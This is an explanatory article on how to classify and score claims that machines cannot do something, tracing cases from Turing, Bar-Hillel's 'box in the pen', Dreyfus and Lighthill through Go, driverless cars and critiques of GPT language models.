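# Difficulty and impossibility in claims that AI cannot do something

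## What is being claimed when someone says a machine cannot do something

A claim about the limits of artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that machines cannot do some task or have some ability, either for now or ever. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have made such claims since about 1950, on subjects including chess, translation, driving, humour and thought. Forecasters use them to set timelines, which are probability distributions over the date at which an AI ability arrives. Safety engineers use them to argue that a system is harmless because it lacks the ability to do damage. Whether a claim can support these uses depends on what kind of claim it is, and "a machine cannot do this" can mean at least three different things.

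### Three kinds of claim

A hardness observation is a report that known methods fail at a task, or that nobody knows how to do it. "No program plays chess as well as a master" was a true hardness observation in 1955. The evidence is a record of attempts, which today is often a low score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a marking scheme used to compare systems. A hardness observation that was true when it was made can become outdated when somebody finds a better method.

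A formal bound is a theorem that no procedure in a stated class solves a stated problem within stated resources. The procedure is usually an algorithm, a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. For example, suppose a sorting algorithm can learn about the items only by comparing two at a time. Fifty items can be arranged in about 3 × 10<sup>64</sup> orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so in the worst case it leaves at least half of the remaining orders possible. Every such algorithm, including any not yet invented, therefore needs at least 215 comparisons on some inputs. The bound does not apply to a postal clerk who sorts letters into pigeonholes by one digit of the postcode, then by the next, because this method never compares two letters.

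A conceptual impossibility argument concludes that machines cannot have an ability because of what the ability is or what machines are. The most famous example is the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program which shuffles symbols by rule does not thereby understand them. To answer it, a critic has to reject one of its premises rather than point to a better test score.

### What a task costs

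Most formal bounds come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time and memory, grow with the size of the input, *n*. An algorithm that checks each of *n* parcels against every parcel in the pile takes about *n*² steps, or 2,500 when *n* = 50. This is polynomial growth, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*. An algorithm that tries every way of dividing the parcels between two vans has 2<sup>*n*</sup> divisions to try, or about 10<sup>15</sup> when *n* = 50. This is exponential growth. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, checking 50 parcels takes a few millionths of a second, while trying every division takes about thirteen days. With 100 parcels, the checking still takes only ten millionths of a second, but trying every division takes some 40 trillion years. Computer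 scientists call a problem intractable when it is solvable in principle but the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the input for solving it to be practical.

It is very difficult to prove that every possible algorithm for a problem is slow, so complexity theorists mostly compare problems with each other. They do this with reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any case of A into a case of B whose answer gives the answer to the original case. A fast algorithm for B would therefore provide a fast algorithm for A, so if A is hard, B is hard too.

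NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard when every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Deciding whether the parcels can be split into two loads of exactly equal weight is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for many problems in scheduling, routing and circuit design, and nearly all complexity theorists think that no such algorithm exists. This belief is called P ≠ NP, and the hardness of NP-hard problems depends on it.

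Even then, "hard" refers to the worst case, the hardest inputs a problem allows, rather than the inputs met in practice. Suppose the fifty parcels weigh whole numbers of kilograms and none weighs more than 30, so the total is at most 1,500. A program can keep a table of the loads, from 0 to 1,500, that the parcels considered so far can make up. Updating the table for every parcel takes about 75,000 steps in all. Exponential running times appear only when the weights have many digits, so a courier firm could run the program every day for years without meeting a hard case.

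### The questions that sort them

Every claim that a machine cannot do something has a scope, which is the set of machines, inputs, resources and standard of success it covers. People who say "never" often leave the scope out, so readers have to work it out themselves.

The meaning of a claim that a machine cannot do something depends partly on which machines it covers. A claim that is true of programs people write rule by rule may be false of programs produced by training, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a program, often billions of them, until its output on examples scores well. A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next piece of it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. The claim's meaning also depends on whether the machine must handle every input or only the usual ones, how much time, memory and data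 it gets, and whether the standard is perfection, the best human or the average professional.

Two more questions separate these kinds of claim. The first is whether a new method could overturn the claim. It could overturn an observation that a task is hard. It cannot overturn a formal bound, though it may fall outside the class of methods that the theorem covers, as the postal clerk's method does. A conceptual argument, if it is sound, holds for every method. The second question is whether the claim limits the machine's behaviour. For example, the claim that a machine could pass every test of understanding and still understand nothing implies nothing about how a machine will perform on any test.

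Each of these claims needs a bridging premise to support a forecast. This is an assumption, often unstated, that connects what an observation, theorem or argument shows to what real systems will do. A hardness observation needs the premise that methods will not change enough to overcome the difficulty before the date in question. A formal bound needs the premise that real systems belong to the stated class and that the task they face includes the hard inputs. A conceptual argument needs the premise that nothing can produce the behaviour without having the ability.

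### Turing's list

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, considered nine objections to thinking machines in 1950. The one he called the mathematical objection starts from theorems of logic, including his own result that for any given machine there are yes-or-no questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. Later writers based arguments against AI on Kurt Gödel's related theorem. Turing accepted the mathematics, but replied that the objection also needed the premise that human minds are free of such limits, which the objectors had asserted without any sort of proof.

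Turing called a second group "arguments from various disabilities". People who argue this way grant everything machines have done so far, but say that no machine will ever be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. Turing remarked that they seldom offered any support for this, and suggested that they were reasoning by induction. A person who has seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly and useless for anything but one narrow purpose, concludes that machines must be like that. Turing thought the sample was poor. He traced many of the limits to small memories. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare, but by then the computer at Manchester could store about 165,000 binary digits.

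Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect more, but this does not show that no machine could do more.

The argument from consciousness is a different kind of claim. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. No sonnet, however good, could meet that demand. Turing noticed that many of the "disabilities" attributed to machines were disguised forms of this argument. If someone describes a mechanism by which a machine might do the thing in question, the objector is unimpressed because he was not asking for a mechanism.

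Turing also made a forecast, and he specified its scope unusually completely, so anyone can check it. He wrote that in about fifty years, a computer with a store of about a billion binary digits would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the two apart after five minutes.

### Two tools for vaguer claims

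Most claims that a machine cannot do something need some work before anyone can check them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat impossibility results as predictions like any other. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, predicts that every perpetual motion machine will fail. They offer two tools for handling such claims.

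One way to clarify a claim that AI cannot do something is to extract a falsifiable prediction from it, meaning a statement that some possible event would show to be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues take as their example an argument by Bruce Edmonds, who built on the "No Free Lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. This result has very few observable consequences, although it seems at first to rule out AI altogether. They point out that it does not forbid an algorithm that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

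The other tool is to expose an argument's hidden assumptions, including ones its author made unconsciously. The philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines. On their analysis, he assumed that a real program on a real computer is more like a reasoner who instantly knows every consequence of its axioms than like a person. Whether that assumption is right is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible.

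Both tools usually leave a weaker claim that is more likely to be true, but they are easy to abuse. Armstrong and colleagues warn against overstating an opponent's conclusion or softening the conclusion of an author one favours. They accept that the original author may disown the extracted prediction. It should be the most reasonable checkable version of what the author wrote.

### "The box was in the pen"

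Machine translation shows how much the sorting matters, because one famous text, by the Israeli philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, supports all three readings. Bar-Hillel began working on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1951, and later reckoned that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on it. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) reports that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and three million dollars a year. Many groups in the field were aiming for fully automatic, high-quality translation. Bar-Hillel thought they were wasting their effort, and gave his reason in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960).

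Bar-Hillel's argument uses a few lines of a children's story, in which Little John looks for his toy box and is happy to find it. One line reads, "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has just two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader picks the enclosure at once because they know how big pens, toy boxes and playpens are. The text does not contain that knowledge, so it does not help to let the machine look at more of the surrounding words, as the mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed in 1949. Somebody would have to supply the knowledge, and since other sentences depend on other facts, the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical". He conceded that such sentences might be rare, perhaps absent from whole articles, but argued that as long as they sometimes appear,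 a machine cannot match a qualified translator unless a human editor corrects its output.

Bar-Hillel's argument can be read as an observation about the difficulty facing the programs of 1960, which combined dictionaries with hand-written rules. Much of his wording supports this reading. He wrote that he knew of no program that could find the right meaning except by an arbitrary trick, and that the goal would not come true "in the foreseeable future". Read this way, the argument implies that programs of that type will go on mistranslating such sentences, but it has no implications for programs that use a different method. He also indicated that learning might be such a method. In the main survey he doubted that machines unable to learn would ever translate well consistently, and on its closing page he left learning machines out of consideration.

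Other phrases sound like a theorem. Bar-Hillel described his appendix as "an almost full-fledged demonstration" that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". He comes closest to a mathematical argument when he remarks that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Whoever knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. One could prove that no finite memory can list all these facts, and would predict from this that no machine that looks up every fact separately can handle every sentence. But few people would want to build such a machine, and Bar-Hillel himself noted a few lines later that people infer these facts rather than store them. He allowed that one could envisage a machine doing the same.

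Seven years earlier, Bar-Hillel (1953) had described the obstacle as a lack of resources. In *Machine Translation*, he estimated that fully automatic, highly accurate translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programming techniques that let the machine learn, or some mixture of the two. This was an engineering estimate rather than a proven limit, and an ordinary one-terabyte drive now holds eight trillion bits.

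Bar-Hillel had helped to prove a real bound on what algorithms can do, but the argument about the pen has no such proof behind it. The proof appears in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962). It concerns whether an algorithm could decide, for any language described by a certain rich type of grammar, whether a simpler type could also describe it. He and his colleagues showed by a reduction that such an algorithm would also solve Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about strings of symbols that the logician Emil Post had already proved no algorithm can solve. The bound therefore applies to all algorithms, even with unlimited resources.

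The conceptual reading rests mainly on the word "imaginable" in Bar-Hillel's claim that "no existing or imaginable program" would get the sentence right, since it covers far more than the software of 1960. The argument would be that translation requires understanding and that computers only manipulate symbols. In the 1962 lectures, Bar-Hillel called the gap between the two enormous, and he credited human language to an innate faculty that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. If only understanding can yield good translations, no computer will ever match a qualified translator, whatever its method. But in the same lectures he treated the premise that good translations require understanding as a matter of fact that might have been otherwise. Texts might have contained enough formal clues for a machine without understanding to produce translations indistinguishable from a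 human's. In his judgement it "just didn't turn out this way". Without that premise, nothing about the quality of machine translations follows from the conceptual reading.

Bar-Hillel's claim also grew broader over time. In 1953 he considered the goal out of reach in the near future, and in 1960 he considered it out of reach "altogether", though he set learning machines aside. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, published in the *Times Literary Supplement* in April 1962, Bar-Hillel (1962) held that fully automatic output would never approach the quality of work by qualified human translators, and called ideas about learning machines premature at best. By July he was calling translation by learning machines "still-born". He again based this on existing systems. The best-known learning program of the day played checkers, and its training only re-ranked strategies that its inventor had already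 written down.

### Scoring the claim

An old claim deserves two separate marks, one for whether it was true as stated, with the scope its author gave it, and one for whether the forecast that the author or his readers drew from it came true. A true theorem can lead to a false forecast if the premise connecting the two is false. Both marks should be based on the words as written at the time, because people unconsciously remember their failed predictions as better than they were, according to *AI prediction case study 1*, a blog post by Armstrong and the same co-authors. A false claim can still be sensible, and the same post recommends that assessors set aside what happened later when they judge whether a prediction was reasonable.

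A claim that a machine cannot do something also needs a fixed standard of success. In a memorandum for a later study, *The Feasibility of High Quality Machine Translation* (1971), the linguist John Lyons observed that nobody can say whether high-quality machine translation is possible before deciding what "high quality" means, since even the best human translators are not perfect. In the 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel had already set the standard at the work of an average qualified translator, mistakes included, and said that he was comparing only averages.

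For a long time the evidence supported him. Researchers did find an alternative to the universal encyclopedia. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) accepts that supplying so much knowledge by hand is impractical and proposes methods that learn from large amounts of ordinary text instead. But sixty years after the appendix, *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested neural translation programs on ambiguities that take common sense to resolve, and the highest accuracy was 60.1 percent.

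In the annual WMT translation contests, expert annotators mark the errors in machine translations and in human translations entered alongside them. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined the results and found that the human version came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it placed second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and the two human versions from English to German placed sixth and ninth of 19. The 2024 results cover only three language pairs, and the human versions varied a good deal in quality, but this is very nearly the comparison that Bar-Hillel asked for.

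*Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, describes giving Bar-Hillel's sentence to Claude. Claude took "pen" to mean an enclosure and gave the right reason, that a box would not fit inside a writing pen. The post notes that the example was presumably in the training data, so it also describes a test with a fresh question, "what suit was the king", which Claude sensibly took to be about playing cards. One conversation is weak evidence, and the contest results are much stronger.

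The hardness observation was true as stated, and the accompanying forecast, that good translation would need human editors for the foreseeable future, held for about six decades. The sweeping version, with its "altogether", was false, because a program that supposedly no one could imagine has existed since 2024 at the latest, at least for the languages in those contests. There was never a formal bound to assess. The premise that translation takes knowledge of the world has held up rather well, and The Universe of Discourse argues from it in the opposite direction, that because Claude speaks coherently, it probably contains something like a model of a large part of the world. The assumption that people would have to write that knowledge down was wrong. Bar-Hillel's narrowest claim, that machines that cannot learn would never translate consistently well, has not failed yet, since the systems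 that outscored the human translators in 2024 were all trained.

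## Observed difficulty from 1956 to 2016: chess, Go, common sense and driving

Critics of AI have argued about many other tasks the way Bar-Hillel argued against machine translation. They claim that known methods fail at the task, that the failure comes from some feature of the task, such as the background knowledge it requires, and that no method in sight can deal with that feature. The first two premises describe the present, and the third connects them to the conclusion that the task is a long way off. Critics wrote down why they thought chess, Go, common sense and driving were hard, and enough time has passed to check each premise.

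### What the optimists had promised

The critics were answering bold forecasts. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon requested funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in the proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They thought ten people working for two months in 1956 could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals.

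In 1957, Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, made four forecasts for the next ten years. He said a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that computers would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He also said most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess forecast, the easiest to date, came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In an exchange of emails, Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

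Some of the famous early forecasts may not be authentic. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of them to their sources, found that Minsky vehemently denied the best-known one, a 1970 magazine quotation promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. But many other optimistic forecasts were real, and they came from the people who knew most about the subject. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, but an outsider's predictions turned out to be much better.

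### Dreyfus and the stalled programs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI research from outside the field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt kept them trying for centuries to make gold from lead.

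Much of the paper reports how AI programs fell short of the claims made for them. Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw had announced a chess-playing program in 1958. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. A leading scientist had praised a geometry program for finding a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof was usually credited to Pappus, around 300 AD. The geometry program's author had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1965 they still were not. Dreyfus saw the same pattern everywhere: quick success on easy cases, then large predictions, then a stall.

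Dreyfus blamed the stall on abilities that people have and programs lacked. One was what he called fringe consciousness. A chess player thinking aloud said he noticed that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended, and only then began to work through possible moves. He could not have checked every piece in turn. Something about the look of the whole board had drawn his eye to the rook, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", as opposed to "counting out" the moves. People can also tell what is essential in a problem. A program from Simon's group planned its way through logic puzzles, but the group had sorted the rules into essential and inessential ones before the program started. The third ability was tolerating ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean pressed up close when the listener is a child in a crowd, and a mile away when the listener is a scientist at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons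 laboratory.

Dreyfus's best example of the problem of common sense is a bet on a horse race. A program could use the horse's age, jockey and past results, and he allowed that it might beat the average handicapper. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A machine that examines every fact that could matter never finishes, while one that works from a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race.

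Dreyfus expected progress on simple formal tasks such as checkers, but very little on chess and Go. He called everyday language, riddles and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns "totally intractable" for digital computers. He wrote that researchers could for now do "nothing directly toward building machines which will be intelligent," and that in the long run they would need computers that were not digital.

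The stalled programs do not support that conclusion, as Dreyfus's own concessions help to show. He admitted that nobody could set a limit on how closely clever rules of thumb might approximate human thinking, and that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. He answered that nobody knew the brain's equations and that solving them would take far too long. His argument rests mainly on this claim about available methods. In a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the mathematician Seymour Papert similarly complained that Dreyfus took his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could.

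Dreyfus also assumed that a machine made of discrete switches can deal only in discrete, explicit facts. He quoted Shannon's hope for a different sort of computer, one that works naturally with patterns and vague similarities and in which no single component does a simple, easily described job. This is a fair description of an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training. Neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, and researchers were already experimenting with small networks when Dreyfus wrote. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe two rival schools of early AI, one built on logic and problem solving and the other on statistics and learning. Most of the failures described in the 1965 paper belonged to the logic school.

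Some of Hubert Dreyfus's observations stayed true much longer than others. He wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, which was true in 1965, but in 1967 he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack. The trouble he saw programs having with ambiguity lasted for decades. Armstrong and colleagues call his work very prescient and think it could have changed AI for the better if it had been less hostile. They seem right about his diagnosis, but anyone who took his advice would have given up on the machines that eventually overcame these difficulties.

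### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Sir James Lighthill for an independent view of AI research. Lighthill was a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work on AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), he described 25 years of disappointment and singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, which is exponential growth in the number of ways to combine a problem's parts.

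A chess player has about 35 legal moves on a typical turn, so a program that looks one move ahead must evaluate about 35 positions. The opponent can answer each move in about 35 ways, so looking two moves ahead requires evaluating about 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions, and looking *d* moves ahead requires about 35<sup>*d*</sup>. In Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, a player typically has about 200 choices. The table gives the time a full search would take at 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue's speed at chess.

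| Moves ahead | Chess positions | Time | Go positions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | under 0.01 seconds | 1.6 billion | 8 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds | 64 trillion | 3.7 days |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 hours | 2.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | about 400 years |

Faster hardware helps surprisingly little. A computer a thousand times faster can search less than two moves further in chess in the same time.

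McCarthy answered in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that much of their work was finding ways to reduce it. One of these ways doesn't change which move the program picks. Suppose a program has found a move that leaves it a pawn ahead whatever the opponent does. It looks at a second move, and the first reply it considers captures its queen for nothing. It can drop the second move without looking at the other 34 replies. If the program happens to try the best moves first, it needs to judge only about 2 × 35<sup>*d*/2</sup> positions. For eight moves ahead, this is 3 million instead of 2.3 trillion. The number of positions still grows exponentially, but the program can search about twice as many moves ahead while judging the same number of positions.

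When Lighthill wrote, the best chess programs played like experienced club players, and masters beat them easily. McCarthy thought master-level play would probably have to wait until programs could represent general patterns on the board. Both he and Dreyfus believed that more search would not be enough. They were wrong, since Deep Blue used a moderate amount of chess knowledge and an enormous amount of search.

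Dreyfus had argued that a program could never define "danger" properly, because whether a piece is in danger depends on other threats, and those threats depend on which pieces are in danger. A machine that searches deeply can get by with a crude definition, because it finds many of the hidden threats by playing out the moves. In *AI as Sport* (1997), written just after the match, McCarthy wrote that the amount of computing this took was a measure of how little people understood the principles of AI. Dreyfus was right that strong human players zero in, but his diagnosis failed for chess because a machine can win without doing so.

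Lighthill was right about general intelligence for the period he covered. He found that programs worked only when their programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. He reported that students of the field generally thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that learn to handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, and none appeared by then. Unlike most claims of this kind, his forecast had an end date, because he refused to speculate beyond 2000.

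He judged narrower tasks less accurately. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on cheques. In the meantime, the report led British academics to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

Neither McCarthy nor Dreyfus thought common sense would be easy, but they disagreed about whether to keep trying. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) recalled that his 1958 proposal for programs with common sense had seemed difficult to carry out from the start, so he had always considered AI likely to be a difficult scientific problem.

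### A hundred years for Go

After Deep Blue's victory, people who wanted a game that machines could not play turned to Go. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (July 1997), the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He said a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

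The article gives two reasons why chess methods would fail in Go. The first is the number of possible moves. Looking 14 moves ahead in chess, with good pruning, means judging 50 or 60 billion positions, which would take Deep Blue four or five minutes. The same search in Go would take a machine of that speed a year and a half. The second, more serious reason is that even a completed search would not help much. A chess program can roughly judge a position by adding up the values of the pieces, with nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Go stones are all alike, and one well-placed stone can give a large territory to the other side. Experts can sense by looking whether a group of stones is "alive" or "dead", but they cannot fully explain how. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He had given his program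 about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas by hand.

Similar arguments were still appearing in 2006, when the Taipei Times quoted Bob Myers, who ran a Go website. He estimated that programs took at least 100 times as long to judge a Go position as a chess position, and had four times as many moves to consider on each turn. But at about that time, programmers found a way to judge positions without expert knowledge, by having the program play thousands of random games from the position to the end and count how many each side won. Ten years after Deep Blue's victory, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players.

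AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, added two neural networks to this kind of search. One narrows the choices to a few promising moves, and the other judges a position by estimating who is winning. DeepMind trained them on games between human experts and then on games that the program played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1, losing only the fourth game, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. In 2017 DeepMind revealed a version that had learned entirely by playing against itself.

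A computer beat a top Go player nineteen years after Hut's estimate that it would take a hundred. Almost everything the Go experts said about the game was correct. Known programs were weak, brute force was hopeless, and strong play did need something like an expert's eye for patterns. AlphaGo succeeded because it had learned to recognize those patterns, whereas the experts had assumed that somebody would have to write them down. The New York Times article also predicted that a victory at Go would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. This was also wrong, because AlphaGo could only play Go.

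### The left turn

Lighthill had cited automatic landing systems for aircraft as a success of conventional engineering that needed no AI. McCarthy replied that a runway is straight, empty and equipped with radio signals. Landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would be harder, and driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be harder still. He wrote that driving would "definitely require AI techniques" and that these were not nearly ready.

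Driverless vehicles still looked unready in 2004. In March, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for them over a course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entry covered just over seven. That year the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which jobs computers would take. They argued that computers are good at work that people can reduce to rules, and gave driving as an example of work that people cannot. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic responds to so many things that Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would reproduce the behaviour.

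That claim is carefully limited to rules, but MIT News soon left out the limit in its headline, *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*. In October 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven themselves about 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over.

The left turn did remain difficult for a long time. *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017), a blog post about a Boston Globe story, reports that Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, expected left turns to take another five to ten years to perfect. He said the hardest cases in driving involve predicting what other people are thinking. This is close to the economists' diagnosis, but Pratt predicted when the problem would be solved because he expected the methods to keep improving. His forecast was about right. In 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, sells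 rides in driverless cars in several American cities, and the cars routinely turn left across traffic. Waymo limits the service to areas it has mapped in detail, and its staff can advise a car remotely when it has trouble. Building a car that can drive anywhere a person can, in any weather, is a harder goal.

Levy and Murnane may well have been right that nobody would discover the rules. Engineers instead trained neural networks on huge numbers of recorded examples, so that the cars could recognise pedestrians and predict what other drivers would do.

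### Moravec's paradox

Researchers had noticed by then that tasks easy for people were often hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec generalized this in *Mind Children* (1988), writing that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so they now feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and humans are rather bad at it.

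The paradox ranks tasks by difficulty, and for the first fifty years of AI the ranking was accurate. In 1957 a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. Fifteen years later, Lighthill found that robot builders were struggling to match even the eye-limb coordination that an octopus can learn. Simon had partly predicted this. Critics often quote against him his 1960 claim that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". But Muehlhauser points out that Simon also predicted in the same passage that people would keep their greatest advantage in work that requires flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

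But this ranking gave no dates, and it depended on how people built the machines. Programmers can write out every step of long division, but nobody knows the steps by which they recognise a cup. Training a machine on examples removes the need to know them. In 2012 a neural network trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs made far fewer mistakes at naming objects than earlier programs had, and by 2015 the best networks did about as well as a person on the same test. Machines therefore learned to name everyday objects, which toddlers can do, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, a game that takes people decades to master. Robots' hands and legs have improved more slowly, as Moravec would have expected.

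Except in chess, the critics in these cases were mostly right about what made the task hard. Ambiguity, the look of a Go position and the intentions of other drivers were real obstacles, and the systems that eventually succeeded had to deal with them. The critics were wrong to assume that no method was in sight, because early versions of the successful methods already existed. A checkers program that improved with practice had beaten a former Connecticut champion before Dreyfus published his paper, and he mentioned it. In 1992, five years before Hut's remark about Go, an IBM researcher had trained a neural network to play backgammon nearly as well as the best humans by having it play against itself. In 1989, fifteen years before Levy and Murnane's book, a network at Carnegie Mellon University had learned to steer a van by watching a person drive. None of these looked like a solution to the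 harder problem at the time, and many equally promising ideas from the same years failed.

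## Observed difficulty in language models: reasoning, planning and new mathematics

Nineteen years passed between Hut's remark about Go and AlphaGo's victory. Claims about what language models cannot do are usually tested much sooner, because companies release new models every few months and anyone can ask them the old questions. Several critics have also published the exact questions that a model failed, so others can check when the failures stopped.

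### Marcus's lists

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a set of simple prompts that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, completed incorrectly. GPT-2 could only continue a text, so Marcus wrote the start of a passage and let the model finish it. When a passage described somebody putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also wrote that somebody who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent "Creole".

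Marcus saw GPT-2 as a test of the old idea that a mind can begin as a blank slate and learn everything from experience. OpenAI had used huge amounts of text and computing power to train the model, and it still had no reliable grasp of who did what to whom, or where, or when. He concluded that it was time to invest in different approaches. This conclusion depended on the assumption that the failures came from the method and would persist in a larger model trained on more text.

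Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander tested that premise. In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) describes giving a late version of GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2 about a hundred times larger, nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. GPT-3 passed between five and seven, depending on how strictly one marks. He also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's, and found no sign of that. Some of the remaining failures were arguably the fault of the prompts. GPT-3 completed a prompt about a person from Trenton, New Jersey, by saying that they spoke fluent Spanish, but Americans rarely mention that they speak fluent English. When Alexander asked more directly for such a person's first language, GPT-3 answered English.

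By then Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had published a new list of failures, this time by the original GPT-3. In one prompt, a person drinks cranberry juice mixed with a teaspoon of grape juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Alexander tried six of the prompts on the newer version and gave it 4.5 out of six. GPT-4, released in 2023, could handle most of the full list.

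Alexander expected each new model to keep fixing the last one's mistakes, and he bet on it with a reader called Vitor, who thought that image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 got confused because they had no internal model of the world. They agreed on five detailed scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if some program drew at least three of the five correctly by June 2025. He announced victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures, and finally won with the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025. That generator is part of a language model and works quite differently from DALL-E 2, so some of the improvement may come from the change of method rather than from size.

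### Instances and the general problem

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that the newer models gave more correct answers, but argued that they had improved only on particular instances. He said the general problems remained, such as reasoning about physical objects and other people or keeping track of where things are, and he saw "zero qualitative change". He added that OpenAI, which keeps its training data secret, might have included the published examples in it.

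Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model failed, so he could not tell whether the newer one had become worse at the others. Retesting only the failures can also make a model seem to improve when it has not changed. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering each of fifteen questions correctly on any run. It will fail about six on the first run, and if it gets those six again, it will pass three or four. When Davis ran the whole second list, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrected ones, but also some that had become worse.

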